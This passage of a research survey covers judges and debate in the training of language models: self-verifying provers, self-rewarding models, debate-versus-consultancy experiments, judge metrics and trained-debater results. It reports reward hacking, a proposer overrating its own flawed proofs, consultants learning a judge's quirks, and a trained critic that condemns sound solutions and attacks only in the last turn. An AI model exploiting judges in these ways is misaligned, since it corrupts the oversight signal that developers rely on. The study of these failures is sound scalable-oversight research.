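A proposer that writes a worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless and describes the faults well, and zero if it rates the proof as perfect. Shao and colleagues added this term because the proposer tended to label its own proofs correct even when the judge could easily find flaws in them.

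Each iteration trains the judge first and then the proposer, so the judge stays fixed while the proposer learns. The proposer's new proofs contain subtler errors, which become training material for the next judge. In the last two iterations, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with an automatic procedure:

1. The judge analyses each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
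3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault holds up, the proof gets a 1. The procedure discards unclear cases or sends them to an expert.

Repeating the analysis helps find errors that the judge detects only occasionally. If a single analysis has a 10 per cent chance of detecting an error, at least one of 64 independent analyses will detect it 99.9 per cent of the time. But if the judge never detects a kind of error, all 64 analyses will miss it. The procedure then labels the flawed proof as correct, and the next judge learns to accept similar proofs. The experts' earlier labels limit this drift, and quality checks found that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement. The risk of drift should grow with the number of iterations run without experts.

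Experts also graded the final model's competition proofs. With a large amount of computation per problem, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. These proofs passed the model's own checks and also satisfied outside graders, which is good evidence that the judge had not drifted far. The results do not show how much of the success came from retraining the judge, because the published comparisons are between finished models.

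#### Checkable tasks as an anchor for uncheckable ones

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), on a model from Moonshot AI, describes a judge that changes throughout reinforcement learning. One model both writes responses and compares them in pairs. The paper calls the second role the critic, but it is a judge in the terminology used here because its rankings supply the reward on tasks such as creative writing. The judge starts with supervised training on preference data, then keeps training on the policy's latest responses to prompts whose answers a program can check. The hope is that correcting the judge on mathematics and code will also make it better at judging essays.

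Written criteria also restrain the judge. Some state the general values the developers want, some target known forms of reward hacking, and human annotators write others for particular kinds of request. The judge can weigh most of them against its own preferences, but developers can make some mandatory.

Checkable tasks anchor the judge on other tasks only if it makes similar mistakes on both. Checked answers in mathematics can teach it that a confident tone does not make a solution right, but they cannot teach it whether a story is moving or whether a longer essay is better. A judge could therefore improve on every checkable task while drifting on the others, and the checked data would not reveal the drift.

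Kimi K2 did well on subjective tasks, scoring 85.0 per cent on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, but the policy that invented usage rules scored even higher there. Human votes are better evidence, because a crude exploit of the judge would probably have put voters off. In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on a public leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 votes. Still, the ranking reflects the whole training process, and the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* does not compare the model with one trained using a frozen judge.

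### Models that judge their own answers

In self-rewarding, no outside label corrects the judge after the start. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argued that a frozen reward model limits what a policy can learn, and that a model which improves at following instructions should also improve at judging, since judging is one more instruction to follow. They began with Llama 2 70B, now long outdated, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of how to grade a response. An iteration then worked like this:

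1. The model writes four responses to each new prompt.
2. The same model grades each response out of 5, three times, and averages the grades.
3. The best and worst responses form a pair, unless their grades are equal.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer the better response, which produces the model for the next iteration.

In "Self-Rewarding Language Models", the judge still stays fixed while it grades one batch of responses, but it changes more than the other judges because its own grades determine how it is trained next. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares responses, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94 per cent to 15.38 and then 20.44 over three successive models. Yuan and colleagues report that the model's grading also improved. Its responses did not improve on mathematics or logical reasoning, which suggests that the model learned to make better use of what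 it already knew. Yuan and colleagues expected the effect to level off eventually.

In later work from 2024, the developers of Meta-Rewarding found that self-rewarding improved the responses but neglected the judge, whose feedback stopped getting better and allowed reward hacking, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Meta-Rewarding gives the model a third role, the *meta-judge*, in which it compares its own gradings, and trains it to prefer the better ones. It also corrects for length, because model judges tend to favour long responses. The meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 does a similar job but learned from experts' ratings. A meta-judge that shares the judge's weights and has no outside labels probably shares many of the judge's errors too.

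Later papers address separate weaknesses of the original self-rewarding method. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps in mathematical reasoning, where the original method did not help. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to make the reward signals inside one model agree, and one of its judging prompts tells the model not to favour a response for its length or position. Agreement makes the preference labels less noisy, but the signals can agree on a wrong judgment.

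A theoretical defence, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), uses a different reward from the grades described above:

reward = log π(response | prompt),

where π is the current model. Suppose a model gives a common misconception a probability of 0.6 and the truth 0.4. The misconception then earns log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more than the truth, and training makes it more likely still. Such a reward can sharpen a model that is usually right, but it has no means of correcting a belief that is wrong and confident. Guarantees for this reward don't automatically extend to a model that writes out a verdict, which might catch the error or might add new ones.

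Some newer methods change the judge's criteria along with the policy. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), another survey, describes EvoRubrics, which trains a policy together with a model that writes grading criteria. It also describes two methods that alternate between training the criteria writer and training the judge that applies the criteria. Written criteria are easier to inspect than weights because a developer can read what changed between two versions, though reading the changes doesn't show how the judge will apply them.

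### How the options compare

| Judge | Stability of the reward rule | Resistance to exploitation | Labels needed | What an audit involves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen for the whole run | Fixed throughout | Errors stay available to the policy | None during training | One judge |
| Retrained each round, as in prover-verifier games | Fixed within a round | Rose over the rounds in attack tests | Correct answers to all training problems | One judge per round |
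| Retrained each iteration, as in DeepSeekMath-V2 | Fixed while the proposer trains | Experts confirmed strong final proofs | Expert scores at first, automatic labels later | Each judge and its automatic labels |
| Updated throughout, as in Kimi K2 | Changes during training | Depends on transfer from checkable tasks | Preference data and a stock of checkable tasks | A judge that keeps changing |
| Self-rewarding | Changes each iteration | Prone to shared errors and length bias | A small initial set | Each judge, with fresh outside labels |

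Retraining the judge between rounds looks like the best compromise where labels exist. The reward stays stationary while the proposer learns, and between rounds the developer can test the judge and return to an earlier version if necessary. The need for labels is a serious limitation for debate. If every problem has a known correct answer, a developer can get higher accuracy by training directly on the answers, so the main remaining reason to train against a judge is legibility. DeepSeekMath-V2 needs fewer labels, but it relies on faults in a proof being easier to confirm than to find. This may also be true of bugs in code, but it is much less clear for questions of taste.

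None of these studies compares a frozen judge, a judge retrained between rounds and a judge updated throughout training while keeping the proposer, tasks and number of labels the same. The attack tests by Kirchner and colleagues come closest, because they compare judges of equal size from different rounds, but they do not include a continuously updated judge. Kim and Lee compare two versions of the prover-verifier game, both of which retrain the judge.

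These systems also lack an opposing critic, so they provide no evidence on whether an updated judge would help debate. In 2023, Anthropic planned to train the judge and debaters together. A fair test of that idea would need four runs, with consultancy and debate each tried once with a frozen judge and once with a judge retrained between rounds. If debate with a frozen judge matched consultancy with a retrained one, the critic would be substituting for the extra labels used in retraining. If retraining helped both equally, a developer would want to use a critic and an updated judge together.

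## Measuring debate, and its effect on judges before training

Four training runs are expensive, so researchers first test whether a critic helps the judge reach the right verdict at all. They count the judge's mistakes when models with no debate training argue over problems with known answers. The measured benefit depends a good deal on how they count the mistakes.

### Scoring a judge

Suppose a proposer answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. One judge accepts all 100 answers. A second tosses a coin for each answer and accepts about 35 right ones and 15 wrong ones. A third reads the answers and accepts 60 right ones and 10 wrong ones.

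| Measure | Accepts everything | Tosses a coin | Reads the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| F1 for right answers | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| F1 for wrong answers | 0 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| MCC | 0 (by convention) | 0 | 0.52 |

The judge that accepts everything gets 70 per cent accuracy only because the proposer is right 70 per cent of the time. If the proposer were right 30 per cent of the time, the judge's accuracy would be 30 per cent.

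*Macro-F1* scores the two kinds of answer separately and averages the results. For the right answers,

F1 = 2 × right answers accepted / (2 × right answers accepted + all the judge's mistakes).

The third judge accepts 60 right answers and makes 20 mistakes, which gives 120/140, or 0.86. For the wrong answers, the formula uses the number rejected, which gives 40/60, or 0.67. The average of the two scores, the macro-F1, is 0.76. The judge that accepts everything never rejects a wrong answer, so its second score is zero and its macro-F1 is 0.41.

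The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth, and −1 for a judge that is always wrong. If a judge accepts a right answers and rejects b, and accepts c wrong answers and rejects d,

MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

For the third judge this is (60 × 20 − 10 × 10) / √(70 × 30 × 70 × 30) = 1,100/2,100, or 0.52. For the judge that accepts everything, b + d is zero and the fraction is undefined, so researchers set it to 0.

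Neither the coin-tossing judge nor the judge that accepts every answer can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and MCC is 0 for both. Macro-F1 is higher for the coin-tossing judge because it rejects more often. A protocol could therefore raise macro-F1 by making a judge more likely to reject answers, without making it better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy

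Every figure in the table describes the judge. The proposer is right 70 per cent of the time in all three columns, whatever the judge decides. A developer can use judge accuracy to see how often the rewards would be correct for the proposer's current answers, but needs proposer accuracy to see how often those answers are correct.

The two can move independently once training starts. Suppose training raises the proposer from 70 right answers in 100 to 85, and the 15 remaining errors are subtle. If the judge accepts 77 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, its accuracy is still 80 per cent, but its MCC has dropped from 0.52 to 0.12. The judge is now nearly useless for improving the proposer further.

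Julian Michael, who worked on several of the early debate experiments, drew the same distinction in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024). Michael said that debate had made supervisors more accurate, but that the aim is to train more accurate models, which those experiments had not done.

### Performance gap recovered

An accuracy of 76 per cent may be impressive or poor, depending on what the judge could do alone and what an expert could do. *Performance gap recovered* puts a result on a scale between the two:

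(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a judge model answered questions about a story it could not read. It was right 48 per cent of the time without help, 54 per cent after consultancy and 76 per cent after debate. A judge that could read the story was right 92.5 per cent of the time. Debate therefore closed 63 per cent of the gap between the unaided judge and the judge with the story (28 of 44.5 percentage points), and consultancy closed 13 per cent.

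The share of the gap that debate recovers depends on the ceiling used. Human judges in the same study scored 60 per cent alone and 88 per cent after debate. Readers in earlier research who could see the text scored 89 per cent, and if that is the ceiling, debate recovers 97 per cent of the gap. But Khan and colleagues chose questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly, so they expected an expert to score above 89 per cent. If the true ceiling is 100 per cent, debate recovers 70 per cent of the gap.

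The same formula works for a trained proposer, with its accuracy before training as the floor and the accuracy of an RLVR run as the ceiling. In the experiment described earlier, gradient regularisation recovered 86 per cent of the gap for the larger policy. Without regularisation the figure was about minus 100 per cent, because training made the policy far less accurate.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

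The early experiments all used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them science-fiction stories. Their results seem to conflict on whether debate works. Differences in how much of the text the judge could see probably explain most of the conflict.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had people write one argument for a correct answer and one for an incorrect answer. Judges who read the arguments did no better than judges who did not. Critics could say that one turn isn't a debate, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired professional writers to add counter-arguments and paid them a bonus when judges chose their side. The judges had up to five minutes with each question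 and could consult the passage. They were right 74.8 per cent of the time without arguments, 72.8 per cent with the opening arguments, and 72.2 per cent with the counter-arguments as well. The difference was not statistically significant.

Both groups of judges in the two-turn experiment also saw the quotations that the writers had picked from the passage. The earlier experiment had already shown that these quotations helped, and the argument around them added nothing in the two-turn experiment.

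In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge altogether. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could read and quote from it, and software verified the quotations. This time judges were significantly more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and found that debate again led to higher accuracy, both for human judges (88 per cent compared with 78) and for the model judge. They also found that showing judges the most persuasive of several arguments made them more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy.

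Hiding the text favours debate because the judge is missing a fact, and a certified quotation supplies it in a form the judge can trust without any skill. A consultant defending a wrong answer can leave out the paragraph that refutes it, and the judge has no way of knowing that the paragraph exists. In a debate, the opponent can expose the omission just by quoting the paragraph. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors in the 2023 consultancies arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

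The consultancy baseline was also weak. The researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always chose the consultant's answer would score 50 per cent. According to Michael, the model judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments chose it about 90 per cent of the time. That judge did badly in consultancy partly because it accepted the consultant's answer too readily, and much of debate's advantage for it comes from seeing two sides and having to choose between them.

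None of this carries over easily to a mathematics problem, where the judge can already see the whole problem and gains nothing from a debater quoting it. The judge has to follow the reasoning, and the debater cannot certify that the reasoning is correct.

### Debates with nothing hidden

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, code, logic and questions about images, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller when no text was hidden from the judge, and debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. They considered the study a sensible check before training, but not direct evidence about debate as a training method.

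The type of judge seems to matter too. The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* had no strong opinion about the story beforehand, which is unusual outside the laboratory. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used topics such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, and recorded what each judge believed before reading the debate. Its debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 people took part in the human experiments.

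People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate. After consultancy it fell slightly, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The improvement from debate is real, but 57.6 per cent is modest for a choice between two statements. The paper also claims that the benefit carries over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but it reports a p-value of 1.0 for this, so the data don't support the claim.

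Model judges gave mixed results. Without a prompt to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Both models already answered most questions correctly, so they were not very weak judges on this material. Panels of people did better still with weighted voting (45.8 per cent before and 65.3 after), but adding more model judges did not help, which suggests that using several copies of a weak judge may not fix it. When several similar models discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

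### When a critic helps a weak model judge

The study by Elasky and colleagues is the closest to the training setups described earlier. The proposer writes its own solution, and the judge sees the whole problem and decides whether the solution is correct. The researchers used 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, which require inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. A program can check the answers in both cases.

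In their consultancy, the proposer defends its own answer for two rounds and is never assigned a wrong one. The judge therefore hears a wrong answer defended only when the proposer has made a mistake, which makes this baseline stronger than the one in the QuALITY experiments. In their debate, a critic first reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. The proposer and critic then speak simultaneously for two rounds. The same model plays both parts, and the judge is a weaker model from the same company.

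| Task | Debaters / judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Correct verdicts in which the judge checked the work: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
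| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |

Debate helped clearly in three of the five pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. The 14.0-point gain on code shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, mainly because consultancy did better with that prompt. Elasky and colleagues consider the smaller figure more reliable. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain on code, since adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap.

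Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected hardly changed. A critic could show that the proposed rule failed on one of the example grids, or name an input on which the program would break. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer is the worse error for training, because it teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. The contrast is weaker with GRPO, because if the judge accepts other answers to the same question, a right answer that it rejects has a negative advantage and training makes that answer less likely.

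#### The two conditions

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when shown only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims.

Debate failed where the critic had little or no lead over the judge in classifying answers. With the gpt-oss models the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and with the smaller Qwen models it was better by only 0.7 points, so neither judge had much to gain from the critic's arguments. Checking was easier than solving in every pairing, including those where debate failed, so it does not explain the difference in results. Models that solved 60 to 74 per cent of problems could classify solutions with an accuracy of 76 to 91 per cent.

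The last column of the table covers the second condition. The researchers produced it by reviewing transcripts and recording whether the judge worked through the problem before reaching a correct verdict. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82 per cent of cases after consultancy and 31 per cent after debate. With a critic present, it mostly reported who had said what instead of checking.

Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the data can't show whether either alone would be enough. The two failures also involved some of the weaker models, and failures occurred only on the code problems. Elasky and colleagues describe the conditions as a hypothesis that fits five cases. They recommend that developers test a critic and a judge on the intended tasks before using debate to assign rewards. This is easy for code but not for research plans, which have no right answer to test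 against.

The successful judges may also have done little checking, since a judge can write out a derivation and still just adopt the critic's conclusion. A later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), compared cases where the critic was right with cases where it was wrong. The larger Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of answers it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems. Still, the post concludes that much of the time the judges were probably accepting the critic's verdict without checking it, despite instructions to verify everything.

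In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore skip the judge and use the critic's opinion as the reward, with little loss in macro-F1. The judge becomes necessary when the critic has an incentive to mislead, and the critic had no such incentive in this experiment.

#### Rebuttals

Rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts. In the successful pairings, verdicts with and without them agreed on 94 to 99 per cent of problems. Elasky and colleagues limit this finding to untrained models. Rebuttals might still help in training, for instance by giving the models more varied material to learn from.

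The later post adds three sets of mathematics results, which show that more talk can do harm. The figures are the judge's macro-F1.

| Debaters / judge | Solution only | Solution and the proposer's defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

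All three judges did worse after hearing the proposer defend its solution than after reading the solution alone. With the gpt-oss pair, the judge scored 0.750 on the solution alone, 0.682 after the proposer's defence, and 0.746 after a debate that included the critic. The critic therefore only recovered nearly all of the loss caused by the defence. The post counts this pair as a success for debate because it compares 0.746 with 0.682.

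The choice of baseline matters for training because the Google DeepMind runs used consultancy without a separate defence. In mathematics, a single critique gains about 7 points over that baseline for the larger Qwen pair, compared with 17 over full consultancy, and gains nothing for the other two pairs. On the logic puzzles, one critique still helps against that baseline, raising the Gemini judge from 0.719 to 0.896 and the Opus judge from 0.621 to 0.761.

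#### Objections from readers

A reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected to macro-F1. Consultancy makes judges agree with the proposer more often. A judge that nearly always gives the same verdict gets a lower macro-F1 than a coin toss would, even if its verdicts are no less informative. The apparent gain from debate might therefore reflect only a change in how often the judge agrees with the proposer.

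Elasky and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in the measure and calculated how much of the difference between debate and consultancy it could explain. If a share s of answers is right and a judge accepts a share p of all answers at random, its F1 for right answers is 2sp/(s + p). Replacing s and p with 1 − s and 1 − p gives its F1 for wrong answers. For the larger Qwen pair on code, s was 0.737, and the judge accepted 79.0 per cent of answers after debate and 86.4 per cent after consultancy. Guessing at those rates would give macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487. The observed difference was 14 points, compared with about 1 point from guessing.

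They also recalculated the results with *Youden's J*, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. J is zero for any judge that guesses, however often it says yes. For the judge that reads the answers in the first example, J is 60/70 − 10/30, or 0.52. Debate was significantly better than consultancy on J in all five pairings that they count as successes, two of them in mathematics.

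This reply answers the objection well. The gains look smaller in plain accuracy, though. They are about 11 points for both pairs on logic, 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair on code, and 2.5 for the same pair on mathematics, where macro-F1 rose by 15.5. Both figures are correct, but they give different impressions of how much debate helps.

The same reader also objected that a critic that is free to agree is not an opponent, and that the setup might be better described as a grader with extra scaffolding. This objection is harder to answer than the first. Researchers need to know whether debate works when the critic is trying to win.

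Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debate was not adversarial. To compare it fairly with consultancy, they had let the critic choose its side, so that neither protocol forced a model to argue for something it thought false. They hope to train models both in a zero-sum game and in one with mixed incentives. In the mixed game, the two models would compete for reward when they disagree, earn nothing when they agree and are right, and lose when they agree and are wrong.

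The objection limits how far the experiment's results apply to training. When these critics made mistakes, they usually endorsed a wrong answer and seldom invented a flaw in a right one, so a judge could follow them fairly safely. A critic rewarded for votes against the proposer would stop endorsing answers, and its mistakes would be invented flaws. The judges' habit of adopting the critic's view, which produced most of the gain, would then lead them to reject right answers.

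### Resolving a disagreement instead of arguing it out

The debaters in all these studies could argue however they liked within limits on length and turns, unlike the players in prover-estimator debate, who have fixed moves. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the weaknesses of free-form debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Another group has tried changing the goal of the conversation.

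In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrow from human mediation. Two models, called consultants, answer a question independently. If their answers differ, they look for the *crux*, the specific premise or step on which they disagree. Each then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this until they agree or have taken five turns. A weak judge then reads the exchange and gives the final answer. In the debates used for comparison, the consultants could not switch answers.

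The test used only expert-level multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two consultants initially answered correctly. The percentages below are averages over three sets of questions, two pairs of consultants and two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Protocol | Final answers correct |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants, no interaction | 57.0% |
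| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| More accurate consultant, no judge | 64.6% |

Exactly one consultant starts with the right answer, so choosing between them at random would be right half the time. Debate did no better than that, and it did worse than showing the judge two separate explanations, so the arguing seems to have removed information these judges could have used. This fits the account by Elasky and colleagues, in which a judge that can't check a claim gains nothing from hearing it disputed.

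Disagreement resolution was more accurate than debate, but the judge contributed little. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, and the judge then accepted their agreed answer at least 99.5 per cent of the time. The protocol therefore mostly measures how good two models are at persuading each other of the truth. On average, it was also slightly less accurate than the better consultant's answer alone. Within each pair, the same model was the better consultant on all three sets of questions. The results differed greatly between pairs. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking gained 21.3 points over debate and ended up ahead of their better consultant, whereas GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 4.3 points and ended up well behind theirs.

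The advantage disappeared with stronger judges. For the GPT and Claude pair, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but lost to it by about 3 points with the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues think a strong judge can extract useful information from a dispute, while a weak one finds it easier to confirm an agreement.

They tested the protocol only with untrained models and assumed that the consultants would follow instructions and reason reliably. That assumption might not hold after training. If the consultants' reward depended on a judge that accepts whatever they agree on, the easiest way to earn it would be to agree, and a false answer that both could settle on quickly would earn the same reward as a true one.

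## What happened when debaters were trained

A model never rewarded for winning debates has little incentive to mislead a judge, so researchers have to train debaters to find out what effect such a reward has. The early training experiments assigned each debater an answer to defend, while two experiments in 2026 let the proposer choose its own answer.

### Assigned sides on reading comprehension

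Anthropic described the first attempt in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The plan was to train the judge extensively on questions with known answers while the debaters trained against each other. The judge could leave a debate undecided if neither side made a clear case, so that an obfuscated argument would not force a verdict.

The experiment used two-choice questions from QuALITY, with the story hidden from the judge. Two copies of a fine-tuned Claude 2 each wrote one argument for an assigned answer. Neither saw the other's argument, because models in earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents. Software checked every quotation from the story, and the judge was told to trust only those that passed.

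The debaters' rewards came from the judge's *logits*, the raw scores from which a language model calculates the probability of each possible next word:

reward = judge's logit for the debater's answer − judge's logit for the other answer.

If the judge gives one answer a probability of 73 per cent and the other 27 per cent, the difference in their log probabilities is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. One debater earns about 1 and the other about −1.

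The debaters learned to win more often. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent. A second judge, trained on the same questions without reading any arguments, stayed at about 67 per cent, so the first judge had learned something about assessing arguments.

Better debaters contributed little to this gain, since the accuracy figures for each version of the judge average over the same mixture of weaker and stronger debaters. When the debaters were equally skilled, accuracy did not clearly rise with their skill. When one was stronger, accuracy depended heavily on which debater had the correct answer, though less so after the judge was trained. Radhakrishnan, who wrote the update, attributed the lack of a clear trend to the abilities of the models available at the time. The next planned step was to freeze the trained judge, give the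 debaters a new kind of question, and see whether the verdicts became more accurate.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael ran a similar test the following year, again on QuALITY. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments and then kept fixed. Before fine-tuning, it had agreed with an untrained consultant 72 per cent of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, first trained to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters.

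Ordinary DPO uses only the information that one response is better than another. Arnesen and colleagues also used how much better it was. They set the target probability that the first of two speeches is preferable to

1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (c₁ − c₂))),

where c₁ and c₂ are the judge's average confidence in the debater's side at the end of debates containing each speech. If these are 0.60 and 0.50, the target is 0.67. If they are 0.90 and 0.50, it is 0.94. A small difference in confidence, which may be due to chance, therefore changes the model less than a large one.

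The model won 31 per cent of its debates against other versions of itself before this training and 67 per cent afterwards. The judge's accuracy in debates between equally skilled debaters rose by four percentage points, or about 17 of the 433 test questions. Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive. The judge accepted their answers 50 per cent of the time, up from 36 per cent, but did not become more accurate.

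Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger versions of consultancy to find out where debate's advantage came from. The figures are averages over all stages of training.

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, read separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, read together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between a single consultant and debate came from hearing both sides. Only the other two could have come from training against an opponent or replying to one. Judges were also as accurate after one round, when neither debater had seen the other's case, as after two. Irving and colleagues had expected refutation to account for most of debate's benefit, but it seems to have contributed very little here.

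The debaters learned different habits from the consultants. The number of quoted words in the debaters' speeches rose by 96 per cent during training, while the consultants quoted less and mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' skills also transferred better to another judge. Across stages of training, the correlation between win rates with the training judge and with an untrained GPT-4o was 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the consultants had learned some of the training judge's quirks.

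Much of the four-point gain could come from debaters quoting more, so the result, like those of the other QuALITY experiments, may not carry over to tasks where the judge can see everything.

### Better proposals and a worse judge

The smaller of the two 2026 experiments came from MATS, an AI safety research training programme. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, played both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. The frozen judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers compared consultancy, RLVR, a debate that ended with the critique, and a longer debate with a rebuttal and a final critique. They trained each version once.

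The proposer's accuracy rose in all four runs. Both debate runs did better than consultancy and worse than RLVR, as the researchers had hoped. When they replaced the Llama judge with another copy of the Qwen model, the methods did not clearly differ. That judge could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

In the longer debate, the Llama judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in emphatic language, for example by insisting that a sound solution was not a complete proof. It also learned to call the proposal correct in its first critique and then attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* treats this tactic as a case of last-mover advantage.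 The Qwen judge also began to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly.

The proposer could improve even under such a judge. Suppose the judge originally accepts 90 per cent of correct solutions and 40 per cent of wrong ones. If half the proposals in a group are correct, the average reward is 0.65, so correct solutions have an average advantage of +0.25 and wrong ones −0.25. After the critic has learned to attack everything, the judge might accept only 20 per cent of correct solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones. The average reward then falls to 0.125 and the advantages shrink to +0.075 and −0.075. A correct solution will probably lose, but training still favours it because it loses less often than a wrong one. The signal is less than a third as strong as before, and it would disappear if the judge rejected both kinds equally often.

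The comparison with consultancy is tentative, because the researchers trained each version only once and had spent more effort improving the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. The finding about the critic's behaviour is firmer, since the behaviour appeared with both judges and is easy to see in the transcripts.

### Debate with a Gemini policy and a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues reported the larger experiment in August 2026. They used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for school students, and kept half of them for validation. The policy was a supervised fine-tuned model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The frozen judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7 per cent of the validation problems by itself. The policy began slightly below this level and soon passed it, so the judge was weaker than the policy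 for most of the training.

The consultancy baseline appears in the paper as RLAIF. The table gives the highest accuracy that proposers reached on the validation problems.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF (no critic) | 3 | 0.7263 |
| Debate | 4 | 0.7474 |
| RLVR | 1 | 0.7730 |

With RLAIF as the floor and RLVR as the ceiling, the performance gap recovered is

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 = 0.45.

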